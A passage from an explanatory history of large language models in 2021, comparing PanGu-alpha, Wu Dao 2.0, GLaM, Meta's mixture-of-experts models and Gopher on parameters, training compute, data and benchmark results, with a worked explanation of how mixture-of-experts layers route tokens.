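The team compared its 2.6-billion-parameter model with CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 16 tasks. PanGu-alpha did better on 11 of them zero-shot and 12 one-shot. With more examples in the prompt it won 13, by the scores in the table, though the text claims 14. These are some of the few-shot results:

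| Task | CPM, 2.6 billion | PanGu-alpha, 2.6 billion | PanGu-alpha, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRC2018, questions about a passage (F1) | 14.6 | 23.2 | 29.2 |
| WebQA, general knowledge (F1) | 12.2 | 33.8 | 41.2 |
| CHID, choosing an idiom (%) | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| C3, common-sense reading (%) | 51.6 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| TNEWS, news topics (%) | 70.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| CMNLI, whether one sentence implies another (%) | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |

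The larger model was clearly better than the smaller one at generating answers, but less consistently better at choosing among given answers. It did worse on CMNLI, and Zeng and colleagues note that OpenAI had seen similar results on such tasks. The topic scores are inflated because the team cut the 15 possible topics to four for each headline to save computation.

These results do not show whether PanGu-alpha matched GPT-3. The team did not run GPT-3 on the Chinese tasks, and its 13-billion-parameter model is less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. According to the printed training schedule, that model was trained on 88 billion tokens, which works out to about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2% of GPT-3's compute. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, reports that many Chinese models of the period were trained and benchmarked only in Chinese, so they often had no test in common with Western models.

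Zeng and colleagues report a perplexity and a collection of text samples for the largest model. Perplexity on held-out web pages fell from 19.33 for the smallest model to 17.69 for the middle one and 15.59 for the largest. Some of the improvement from the middle model to the largest probably comes from the training data, because the test pages came from Common Crawl, which supplied 63% of the largest model's training text but only 10% of the text for the other two.

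The samples include classical poems, couplets, fiction, dialogue and news summaries. The team judged about 90% of the samples acceptable in the kinds of writing the model did best. Its answers to open questions were weaker. One answer, to a question about how clever cats can be, mentioned cats that had undergone cosmetic surgery and cats that enjoyed fishing. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such answers contain irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. VentureBeat reported that the team hadn't tested the model for bias or toxic language.

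PCNL said the benchmarks were missing because the largest model's files took up about a terabyte, running the model required 64 Ascend processors, and testing it was slow. The laboratory promised results "as soon as possible".

### 40 billion tokens or 409 billion?

Published figures for how much text the largest PanGu-alpha model was trained on differ by a factor of ten, so it is unclear whether the model matched GPT-3 in training compute.

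The highest count comes from the printed schedule. Every sequence had 1,024 tokens. The batch was 2,048 sequences for the first 130,000 steps and 1,024 for another 130,000, since the team moved half of the processors to other experiments:

$$130{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}024 + 130{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \approx 409 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The table of training sources implies a lower total. Three passes through the 5.8 billion encyclopedia tokens make 17.4 billion, and if that was 6.9% of the training text, the total was about 252 billion. The same calculation for Common Crawl gives 238 billion. The token counts for e-books, news and public datasets apparently include the repeats already, since multiplying tokens by passes in all five rows gives 318 billion, which contradicts the printed shares. The public datasets could also hardly contain 25.8 billion tokens in 27.9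 GB, because a single Chinese character normally takes three bytes. Dividing 25.8 billion by the 3.65 passes gives 7 billion, the figure that Zeng and colleagues report for the same datasets in the smaller models' training text.

VentureBeat reported that PanGu-alpha was trained on only 40 billion tokens and called it "comparatively undertrained". It compared this with the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's corpus, but should have used the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Clark also concluded from the paper that the team had trained PanGu-alpha on "way fewer tokens" than GPT-3. Both probably relied on the paper's plot of training loss against tokens.

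| Basis | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 40 billion | 0.2 | 5.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Shares and passes of the sources | about 250 billion | 1.2 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Training schedule | 409 billion | 2.0 | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

Estimates of PanGu-alpha's training compute range from about a sixth of GPT-3's to about 1.6 times GPT-3's. The research institute Epoch AI calls a model large-scale if it used more than 10²³ FLOP, and the lowest estimate is below that threshold while the highest is above it.

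The hardware's speed doesn't show whether the team completed the full training schedule. VentureBeat put the peak speed of an Ascend 910 at 256 teraFLOP/s. If the processors had run at 20% of that, as Naver's GPUs did, the full schedule would have taken about 75 days. At the 34% that Narayanan and colleagues' measurements imply for GPT-3, it would have taken 44 days. The corpus includes web pages from December 2020, so the team had less than four months to clean the text, train the model and write the paper, which is tight but possible.

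The paper's wording suggests that the training run was finished. Zeng and colleagues mention the move to 1,024 processors as part of the training, and this move was scheduled for step 130,000. With a batch of 2,048 sequences, the model would have reached only about step 19,000 after 40 billion tokens.

The results fit a short training run better. The largest PanGu-alpha is 16 times the size of the middle one, or four doublings. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, loss falls by about 5% with each doubling, so the largest model's loss should have been about 19% lower. The perplexities correspond to losses of 2.75 and 2.87, only 4% apart, even though the largest model had the more suitable training text. This isn't decisive, since the step from 2.6 billion to 13 billion parameters also reduced loss less than the rule predicts. But Naver's HyperCLOVA paper, published that September, still described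 the 207-billion-parameter PanGu-alpha as being in training.

Most likely, the schedule and the data table describe the planned run, and the published perplexity and samples come from an early stage of it. If so, 40 billion is roughly the right token count for the model in the paper, and PanGu-alpha was GPT-3-scale in parameters but not in training compute. Zeng and colleagues wrote that the losses were still falling at the end of training and that their models were "still under-trained".

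Huawei's later work doesn't suggest that a much better version followed. In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) initialized Huawei's next large language model with the parameters of the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-alpha. They also used that version as the baseline in their tests, although Huawei and its partners had announced a version 16 times larger two years earlier.

### What the team released

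In April 2021, Zeng and colleagues were still deciding whether to publish the models or offer them through an API. PCNL later posted the weights of the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter models, with the code to train and run them, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also published a way to run the 13-billion-parameter model on one Ascend processor instead of eight, and instructions for using the models on GPUs. The project page lists the 200-billion-parameter model but has no link to download it.

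Outsiders still got more from PCNL than from OpenAI, AI21 or Naver in 2021. A Chinese university or company could adapt the 13-billion-parameter model without asking permission. To get a model as large as GPT-3, it would have had to repeat the training with PCNL's code on about 2,000 processors of its own.

### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

In the autumn of 2021, the Chinese server manufacturer Inspur presented Yuan 1.0, a dense model with 245 billion parameters, 40% more than GPT-3. Other Chinese developers were turning to mixture-of-experts models such as Wu Dao 2.0, but Inspur's researchers argued that only dense models such as GPT-3 and PanGu-alpha had shown good zero-shot and few-shot results. They also wanted to make training more efficient, because they thought GPT-3's cluster of 10,000 GPUs was out of reach for most researchers. Gold, an analyst who spoke to AIwire (2021), noted that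 Inspur had not highlighted the cost of its own effort, which he bet was "quite a lot". He said companies would weigh that cost against the return before using such models widely.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, followed in December 2021 with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with 260 billion parameters. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Wang, Sun and colleagues list Peng Cheng Laboratory as Baidu's partner. One of those colleagues was Wei Zeng, the first author of the PanGu-alpha paper. Unlike the largest PanGu-alpha, Titan has benchmark results that other developers could compare with their own. Ren and colleagues at Huawei list its average score on 16 zero-shot tasks as 60.7, against 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-alpha, which is one-twentieth the size. In 2022, Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* reported that a model with 130 billion parameters, half as many as Titan, beat Titan on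 Chinese tasks, by 24% on seven zero-shot tasks and 13% on five others.

### Huawei's Pangu models in 2025

Huawei kept the Pangu name and continued to train models on its own processors. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter *Recode China AI*, reported in June 2025 on Pangu Ultra MoE, a sparse model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on more than 6,000 Ascend processors, about three times as many as the PanGu-alpha team used. The encyclopedia article *Huawei PanGu* dates version 5.5 of the model family to the same month and lists its licence as open source.

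## Wu Dao 2.0 and the mixture-of-experts models

On 1 June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and more than eight times as many as PanGu-alpha. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its parameter count doesn't show how much computation went into it. Google had already built three such models larger than GPT-3, and published the first only a month after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

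### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately with two large matrices. In a dense model with GPT-3's proportions, the feed-forward part holds two thirds of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward parts side by side, called experts, each with its own parameters. Nobody assigns the experts subjects to specialize in. The Google researcher Noam Shazeer and his colleagues introduced this kind of layer to language models in 2017.

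For each token, the layer does the following:

1. A small matrix, the router, turns the list of numbers that represents the token, x, into one score per expert, h_i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

2. The layer selects the experts with the highest probabilities, usually one or two, and skips the others.
3. Each selected expert processes the token and produces an output, E_i(x).
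4. The layer multiplies each output by the expert's probability and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{selected}} p_i\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose the router gives four experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With two experts per token, the output is 0.5 E₁ + 0.3 E₂. Some designs first rescale the two weights to add up to 1, giving 0.625 and 0.375. With one expert per token, the output is 0.5 E₁.

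The weights in step 4 also make it possible to train the router. An expert is either selected or not, so a tiny change in its score usually doesn't affect the selection, but its weight changes smoothly with the score. If giving an expert more weight would have lowered the loss, training can raise its score for similar tokens.

Shazeer's team had assumed that the router had to send each token to at least two experts to learn which was better. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) found that one was enough. In tests with 128 experts, the best one-expert model reached a target loss in 62.8 hours and the best two-expert model in 68.7. T5-Large, a dense Google model that does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token as the one-expert model, took 131.1 hours.

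### Load balancing, capacity and communication

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The others get hardly any training, and the chips that hold them wait for the busy ones to finish. Developers therefore add a penalty to the loss. Fedus and colleagues used

$$\alpha \times N \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where N is here the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally busy experts, N times the sum is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with near certainty, it is 4. Training can't adjust f_i directly because it only counts selections, but it can lower P_i for an overloaded expert. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which balanced the load without interfering with the main task of predicting text.

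The balance is never perfect, so developers also limit how many tokens an expert can take from each batch:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}.$$

With 1,024 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 320 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to one of them, the layer drops 80. A dropped token skips the expert and goes on to the next layer unchanged. A higher capacity factor means fewer dropped tokens, but it wastes memory and computation on empty slots. TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, require the size of every array to be fixed before a program starts, so slots can't be added as needed. Fedus and colleagues' models typically dropped less than 1% of tokens and did best with little or no spare capacity.

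The experts sit on different chips, so the numbers representing a token must travel to the selected expert's chip and back. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange, because any chip may have tokens for any other. Data parallelism needs one exchange per batch, but a mixture-of-experts model needs exchanges at every sparse layer, in both the forward and backward passes. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the software behind Wu Dao 2.0, measured how much these exchanges can slow computation. Two GPUs in separate servers delivered half the performance of one GPU alone, and going from two GPUs to eight raised throughput only 2.5 times.

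### Total and active parameters

A layer with a width of 1,000 has 12 million parameters by the formula 12 × width², with 4 million in the attention part and 8 million in the feed-forward part. Replacing the feed-forward part with 64 experts of the same size gives the layer 4 + 64 × 8 = 516 million parameters, plus a negligible number in the router. If each token goes to two experts, only 4 + 2 × 8 = 20 million of them are active.

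An expert that doesn't process a token does no arithmetic for it in the forward pass, and there is nothing to compute for it in the backward pass. The rule for training compute therefore becomes

$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D.$$

For a billion tokens, this gives:

| Layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 million | 12 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
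| 64 experts, one used | 516 million | 12 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 64 experts, two used | 516 million | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 128 experts, two used | 1,028 million | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Doubling the number of experts almost doubles the total number of parameters but leaves the compute the same. A developer with enough hardware memory can therefore announce a much larger model without using much more compute to train it.

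### GShard and Switch Transformer

In June 2020, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a Google model with 600 billion parameters that translated 100 languages into English. The model replaced the feed-forward part of every other layer with a set of experts and sent each token to at most two of them. Training took four days on 2,048 TPU cores, or 22 core-years. The team's best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years and translated less well. Enlarging the sparse model from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, a factor of 16, increased training compute by a factor of only 3.6.

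In a dense model, more parameters always mean more arithmetic. In January 2021, Fedus and colleagues tested whether extra parameters helped even when the arithmetic per token stayed the same, and found that they did. With 64 experts, a sparse version of the small T5-Base model reached the dense model's quality in a seventh of the time, though adding more experts brought diminishing returns.

The largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each of its 15 layers. It needed about 890 billion operations to process a sequence, a seventh of the 6.3 trillion needed by T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. After the same number of training steps, Switch-C predicted missing words better, with a loss of 1.043 against T5-XXL's 1.095.

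The same team also built Switch-XXL, which had only 395 billion parameters but did as much arithmetic per sequence as T5-XXL. It reached a still lower loss, 1.008, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its arithmetic, so extra experts are useful but can't fully replace computation.

Neither Google project was a direct rival to GPT-3. Lepikhin and colleagues built a translation system, and Fedus and colleagues trained their models to fill in missing passages and tested them mainly after fine-tuning. Nobody had yet shown that a sparse model of this size could learn tasks from examples in a prompt as GPT-3 did.

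### What BAAI announced and what it documented

BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual forum in Beijing. Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua and a vice director at BAAI, led the work. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that the model had broken the Switch Transformer's record of 1.6 trillion parameters. The journalist Chen Du wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021) that senior members of the institute believed they were in a race. According to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, Wu Dao could understand and generate text and images, and worked in Chinese, English and other languages.

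Western reports focused on the model's size. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described Wu Dao 2.0 as roughly ten times the size of GPT-3 and "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* made the same size comparison and treated the model as an example of what Jack Clark called "model diffusion", in which several states and companies develop models like GPT-3.

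FastMoE, the training software, is the best-documented part of the project. Google's software for sparse models depended on the company's TPUs, so Tang's group wrote a version for GPUs and PyTorch and released the code. A developer could replace the feed-forward parts of a Megatron-LM model with experts using two lines of code. In Zeta Alpha's July 2021 interview, *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, Tang called FastMoE the "cornerstone" of Wu Dao and said that reaching a trillion parameters without it would have been very difficult.

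The FastMoE paper, published in March 2021, doesn't describe a trillion-parameter model. In its largest training test, He and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 96 experts per layer on eight GPUs. A dense model with nearly the same amount of arithmetic completed training steps about three times as fast, but the mixture-of-experts model had the lower loss after 70 hours. FastMoE did not yet have load balancing, and in July, a month after the Wu Dao 2.0 announcement, Tang told Zeta Alpha that work on it was still in progress.

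Tang also said that Wu Dao was based on GLM, a method for combining different kinds of language-model training. The wider project included smaller models with their own papers, such as the image generator CogView and the language model CPM-2. These papers show that the researchers could build capable models, but not how well the 1.75-trillion-parameter one worked. Tang's group later used GLM for GLM-130B, a dense model.

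Outsiders could use the FastMoE code but had little chance to test the large model. Hecate He reported on the AI news site Synced that the team behind the first Wu Dao planned an API for companies and individuals. A few months later, a commenter in *New GPT-3 competitor* listed the Wu Dao models among those that were not "meaningfully publicly accessible" and noted that details were scarce, including about any sparsity. In January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on Microsoft's competing software, still found no published results from large-scale training with FastMoE. The claims about Wu Dao's abilities therefore rest mainly on statements by BAAI and Tsinghua.

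### Why "ten times GPT-3" misleads

The comparison sets Wu Dao's total parameters against a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, a paper on a later Google model, counted the active parameters of several systems:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| GShard | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
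| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | unknown | unknown |

If Wu Dao 2.0 activated the same share of its parameters as Switch-C, it used about 1.7 billion per token, a hundredth as many as GPT-3. If it activated the same share as GLaM, it used about 140 billion, still fewer than GPT-3. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Wu Dao 2.0 was GPT-3-scale by total parameters, but the published figures don't show whether it was GPT-3-scale by training compute.

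Total parameters still matter, since Fedus and colleagues had shown that a model can benefit from experts it rarely uses. But quality does not rise at a fixed rate with total parameters. Tang told Zeta Alpha that it was "not guaranteed" that a sparse model with more parameters would perform better. Jiaao He, the lead author of FastMoE, said in the same interview that the general ability of such models was "still unclear".

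### GLaM against GPT-3

Two papers from December 2021 showed much more clearly what sparse models could do. Du and colleagues at Google trained GLaM to predict the next token, as OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and tested it the same way on 29 of the GPT-3 paper's tasks.

GLaM has 64 layers with a width of 8,192. Every other layer has 64 experts, and each token goes to two of them. The published dimensions show where its parameters are:

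| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in 32 layers | 1,100 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Attention, in all 64 layers | 34.4 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Ordinary feed-forward parts, in 32 layers | 25.8 billion | 25.8 billion |
| Embedding table | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |

Without rounding, the active parameters add up to the 96.6 billion that Du and colleagues report. Almost two thirds of these active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, although the experts hold nearly 95% of the model's total parameters.

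| Average over 29 tasks | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| One-shot | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Few-shot | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Operations per token when in use | 350 billion | 180 billion |
| Energy for training | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh |

The advantage was especially clear on general knowledge. Given one example, GLaM answered 75.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for GPT-3. Having many experts may give a model more room to store facts. Fedus and colleagues had also seen larger gains on knowledge questions than on reasoning.

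These results show that a sparse model could match GPT-3's few-shot ability with about half the computation per token. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from sparsity, because Google also trained GLaM on different text and on 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3. Data quality mattered too, as Du and colleagues showed with a smaller version of GLaM, which did better when its web text came from 143 billion filtered tokens than from about 7 trillion unfiltered ones.

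An earlier checkpoint of GLaM, trained on 280 billion tokens, allows a fairer comparison with GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion. It already beat GPT-3 by a wide margin in four of six combinations of task type and number of examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues also trained dense models on the same text. The sparse and dense models performed about equally at small sizes, but at larger sizes the sparse ones did better for a similar amount of computation per token.

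The energy figures say more about the hardware. By the 6ND rule, with active parameters, GLaM's full training run took

$$6 \times (96.6 \times 10^9) \times (600 \times 10^9) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is about 10% more than GPT-3's. Yet it used only about a third of the energy, so each operation must have taken about a third as much. Du and colleagues credit Google's newer TPU-v4 chips and its software as well as the sparse design. The checkpoint at 280 billion tokens separates the two effects. It had used half of GPT-3's compute and a sixth of its energy, so sparsity and the slightly shorter run account for a factor of two, and better hardware and software for a factor of three.

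### Meta's matched dense and sparse models

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta (2021) removed most of these confounding factors in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four sparse ones with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion, all on 300 billion tokens from the same English corpus. Each sparse model had the same depth and width as one of the dense models, but had 512 experts in every other layer and sent each token to two of them.

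| Model | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Zero-shot, six tasks | Few-shot, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 17.1 | 72.2% | 69.3% |
| Sparse, 1.1 trillion | 22.3 | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Dense, 13 billion | 32.7 | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 430 | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The compute figures are more than a third higher than 6ND would give, apparently because they include recomputing activations, but only the ratio between them matters here. The largest sparse model had over six times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used only about 5% of the training compute. It scored within two points of GPT-3 zero-shot but almost seven points lower few-shot. This trillion-parameter model performed about as well as a dense model with 13 billion parameters.

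The sparse model also used 30% more compute than its dense counterpart, the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the two dense models in the table suggests that a dense model with equal compute would score about 73.0% zero-shot and about 70.3% few-shot. That would reduce the sparse model's zero-shot advantage from nearly three points to two and eliminate its few-shot advantage. Artetxe and colleagues noted that worked examples in the prompt helped the sparse models less than the dense ones.

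To express the advantage as a saving, they estimated how much compute a dense model would need to reach the same performance. The answer depended on the test:

- On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, dense models needed 8 to 16 times as much compute.
- On the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of 22 kinds of text, they needed two to four times as much.
- The saving also shrank with size. It was about fourfold against dense models trained with 2 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and about twofold near 30 × 10²¹ FLOP.

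The largest sparse model barely beat its dense counterpart on the Pile's mathematics problems, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66. Those problems had little in common with the training text, and the experts seem to help most with text that resembles it.

The data stop far short of GPT-3's compute, so they are only weak evidence that the shrinking advantage eventually vanishes. Artetxe and colleagues tested only one sparse design and took its training settings from dense models. GLaM used fewer, much larger experts and kept its advantage at a far higher compute budget, which suggests that Meta's design was part of why the advantage shrank.

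### Memory, fine-tuning and unstable training

Sparse models save arithmetic but not memory. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's 1.1-trillion-parameter model takes up 2.2 terabytes and needs 28 GPUs with 80 GB each. The dense 13-billion-parameter model, which was about as good, takes up 26 GB and fits on one. Du and colleagues acknowledged that sparse models need more devices and are expensive to run when few people are using them. A company with heavy traffic could keep all the experts busy and benefit from the lower arithmetic per token, but a university running a model for a few researchers was better off with a dense one.

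A developer can also train a small dense model to imitate a large sparse one, a method called distillation. Fedus and colleagues used it to cut the parameters by 95%, which makes the model much easier to run, but they kept only about 30% of the sparse model's improvement over a small dense model.

Fine-tuning was a more surprising weakness. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, Meta's sparse model with 207 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 42.2% after fine-tuning, while its dense counterpart rose from 58.4% to 74.1%. The sparse model also got worse on two other tasks but improved on several more. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way and suggested that sparse ones might need a different method.

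Fedus and colleagues had been more successful. During fine-tuning, they randomly switched off 40% of the values inside the experts, compared with 10% elsewhere, to stop the model from memorizing small datasets. Their sparse version of T5-Base then scored 79.5 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, while the dense version scored 75.1. But they too had a result they couldn't explain. Switch-C scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, and Switch-XXL scored 89.6, although the two models predicted text about equally well.

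Sparse models could also be unstable in training. The router's calculations are sensitive to rounding, and one of Fedus and colleagues' models failed when they used 16-bit numbers throughout. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router solved the problem without slowing training. Smaller starting values for the parameters also helped. These remedies worked for Switch-C but not always for Switch-XXL, which did far more arithmetic per token, and the team didn't complete the training planned for that model. For GLaM, Du and colleagues skipped updates that contained invalid numbers and went back to an earlier checkpoint when training went wrong.

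Later developers found ways to manage these problems, and sparse designs became common among the largest models with open weights. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's report on its 718-billion-parameter model, describes sparse models with close to a trillion parameters as "dominating the realm of most capable language models". Huawei compared its model's performance with DeepSeek R1's, a sparse Chinese model with open weights. Both models were trained further after learning to predict text, so the poor fine-tuning results of 2021 did not reflect a fundamental limit.

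In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's team still named communication, memory and uneven load as the three main engineering bottlenecks. In the model's sparse layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one expert that every token uses. The team found that a penalty in the loss reacted too slowly to changes in load, so its software also predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between processors. The software overlaps communication with computation and temporarily moves some activations out of the processors' memory. These and other changes raised the share of the processors' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic from 18.9% to 30%. That is close to the 34% implied by Narayanan and colleagues' 2021 measurements for a dense model of GPT-3's size, although the hardware was different.

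## Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, the dense models larger than GPT-3

While other laboratories turned to experts and routers, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia kept to dense models and built the two largest of 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) in October. DeepMind published Gopher in December, about a year after training it. Both teams spent most of their extra computing power on parameters, and neither used more training tokens than OpenAI had for GPT-3:

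| | GPT-3 | Gopher | MT-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 530 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 80 | 105 |
| Width | 12,288 | 16,384 | 20,480 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 270 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

### Gopher's design

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of six models, the largest of which is Gopher. The others have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset, so the data can't explain differences between them.

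The team made two changes to the GPT-2 architecture. One concerns normalization, the step that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking too much between layers. The usual method subtracts the average of a token's numbers and then divides by their standard deviation. Gopher uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides each number by the root mean square of all *w* numbers (*w* being the width):

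$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{w}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

The other change is how the model represents word order. GPT-3 has a learned list of numbers for each of 2,048 positions and none for later positions. Gopher's attention layers instead use the distance between two tokens. This let DeepMind run the model on longer texts than it was trained on, by treating every distance above 2,048 as 2,048. The longer texts improved its predictions for scientific articles and code more than for books, which surprised the researchers.

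Gopher has about 280 billion parameters, partly because it uses relative distances between tokens. The usual formula, 12 × layers × width², gives 258 billion. The distance calculation needs one more width × width matrix in each layer, which adds 21.5 billion, and the token table adds 0.5 billion.

### MassiveText

DeepMind collected 10.5 TB of text, almost all of it English, and called it MassiveText:

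| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own web pages) | 506 billion | 48% | 0.28 |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% | 0.14 |
| C4 (an existing web dataset) | 182 billion | 10% | 0.16 |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 0.04 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 3% | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% | 1.5 |

Gopher's training used less than 13% of these tokens, so DeepMind had plenty of text left when it stopped.

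OpenAI had used a classifier to select web pages resembling Wikipedia and other curated sources. DeepMind decided against this because it might discard certain dialects or the writing of certain groups. It filtered MassiveWeb with simple rules instead. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of its words had to contain a letter, and the page had to include at least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed pages made up mostly of bullet points and pages in which more than 30% of the lines were duplicates. Google's SafeSearch filter removed explicit material.

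To find near-duplicates, the team compared the 13-word sequences in each pair of documents. If two documents shared more than 80% of their combined sequences, the team deleted one of the documents at random. It used the same threshold to remove training documents that resembled four of its test sets.

DeepMind checked the filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 GB of text from each stage of filtering. The quality rules greatly improved predictions on three test sets, and removing duplicates improved them further. The finished MassiveWeb gave better results than C4 or an open copy of GPT-2's web data. DeepMind also tried seven mixtures of the four main sources. More books helped on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, and more C4 helped on C4's own test pages. DeepMind chose a mixture that did well on all the test sets.

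### Training on TPUs

DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's TPUv3 chips. The parameters and Adam's running averages take up about 2.8 terabytes, and one TPU core has about 17 GB of memory, so just holding them takes at least 160 cores. The team divided the optimizer's data and the layers' matrices among the chips and recomputed activations, much as others did with GPUs.

The main difference was in how the chips were connected. Google links up to 1,024 TPUv3 chips into a "pod" with a fast network. Splitting both the matrices and the batch inside a pod reduced speed by only about 10%, so DeepMind used a pipeline only between pods, where the links are slower. Teams with GPUs had to start pipelining as soon as a model outgrew an eight-chip server.

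To save memory, DeepMind stored Gopher's parameters only in bfloat16, a choice it later regretted. This 16-bit format covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Ordinary rounding would have erased many small updates, so the team rounded at random. If an update took a parameter a tenth of the way to the next value bfloat16 could represent, the parameter moved there one time in ten and otherwise stayed the same.

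This is correct on average, but Rae and colleagues found after training that many parameters had stayed the same for many steps, which hurt the model. In tests with the 417-million-parameter version, keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates solved the problem. Gopher is therefore probably somewhat worse than the same design could have been.

### Gopher's results on 152 tasks

DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Of these, 57 are the subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams that range from law to physics, and 62 come from BIG-bench, a set of tasks built by many research groups. Published results for other language models were available on 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best earlier result on 100 of those, or 81%.

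That percentage needs careful interpretation because MMLU makes up almost half of the 124 comparisons and some of the earlier BIG-bench records were very low. The record for identifying figures of speech, for example, was 10.0%. Gopher scored 52.7%, but DeepMind's model with 7.1 billion parameters also beat the record, with 16.8%.

Direct comparisons with GPT-3 give a more uneven picture:

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher |
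|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects (five examples) | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| RACE-high, high-school reading (few-shot) | 46.8% | 71.6% |
| RACE-middle, middle-school reading (few-shot) | 58.1% | 75.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (zero-shot) | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning (zero-shot) | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to (zero-shot) | 70.2% | 70.1% |
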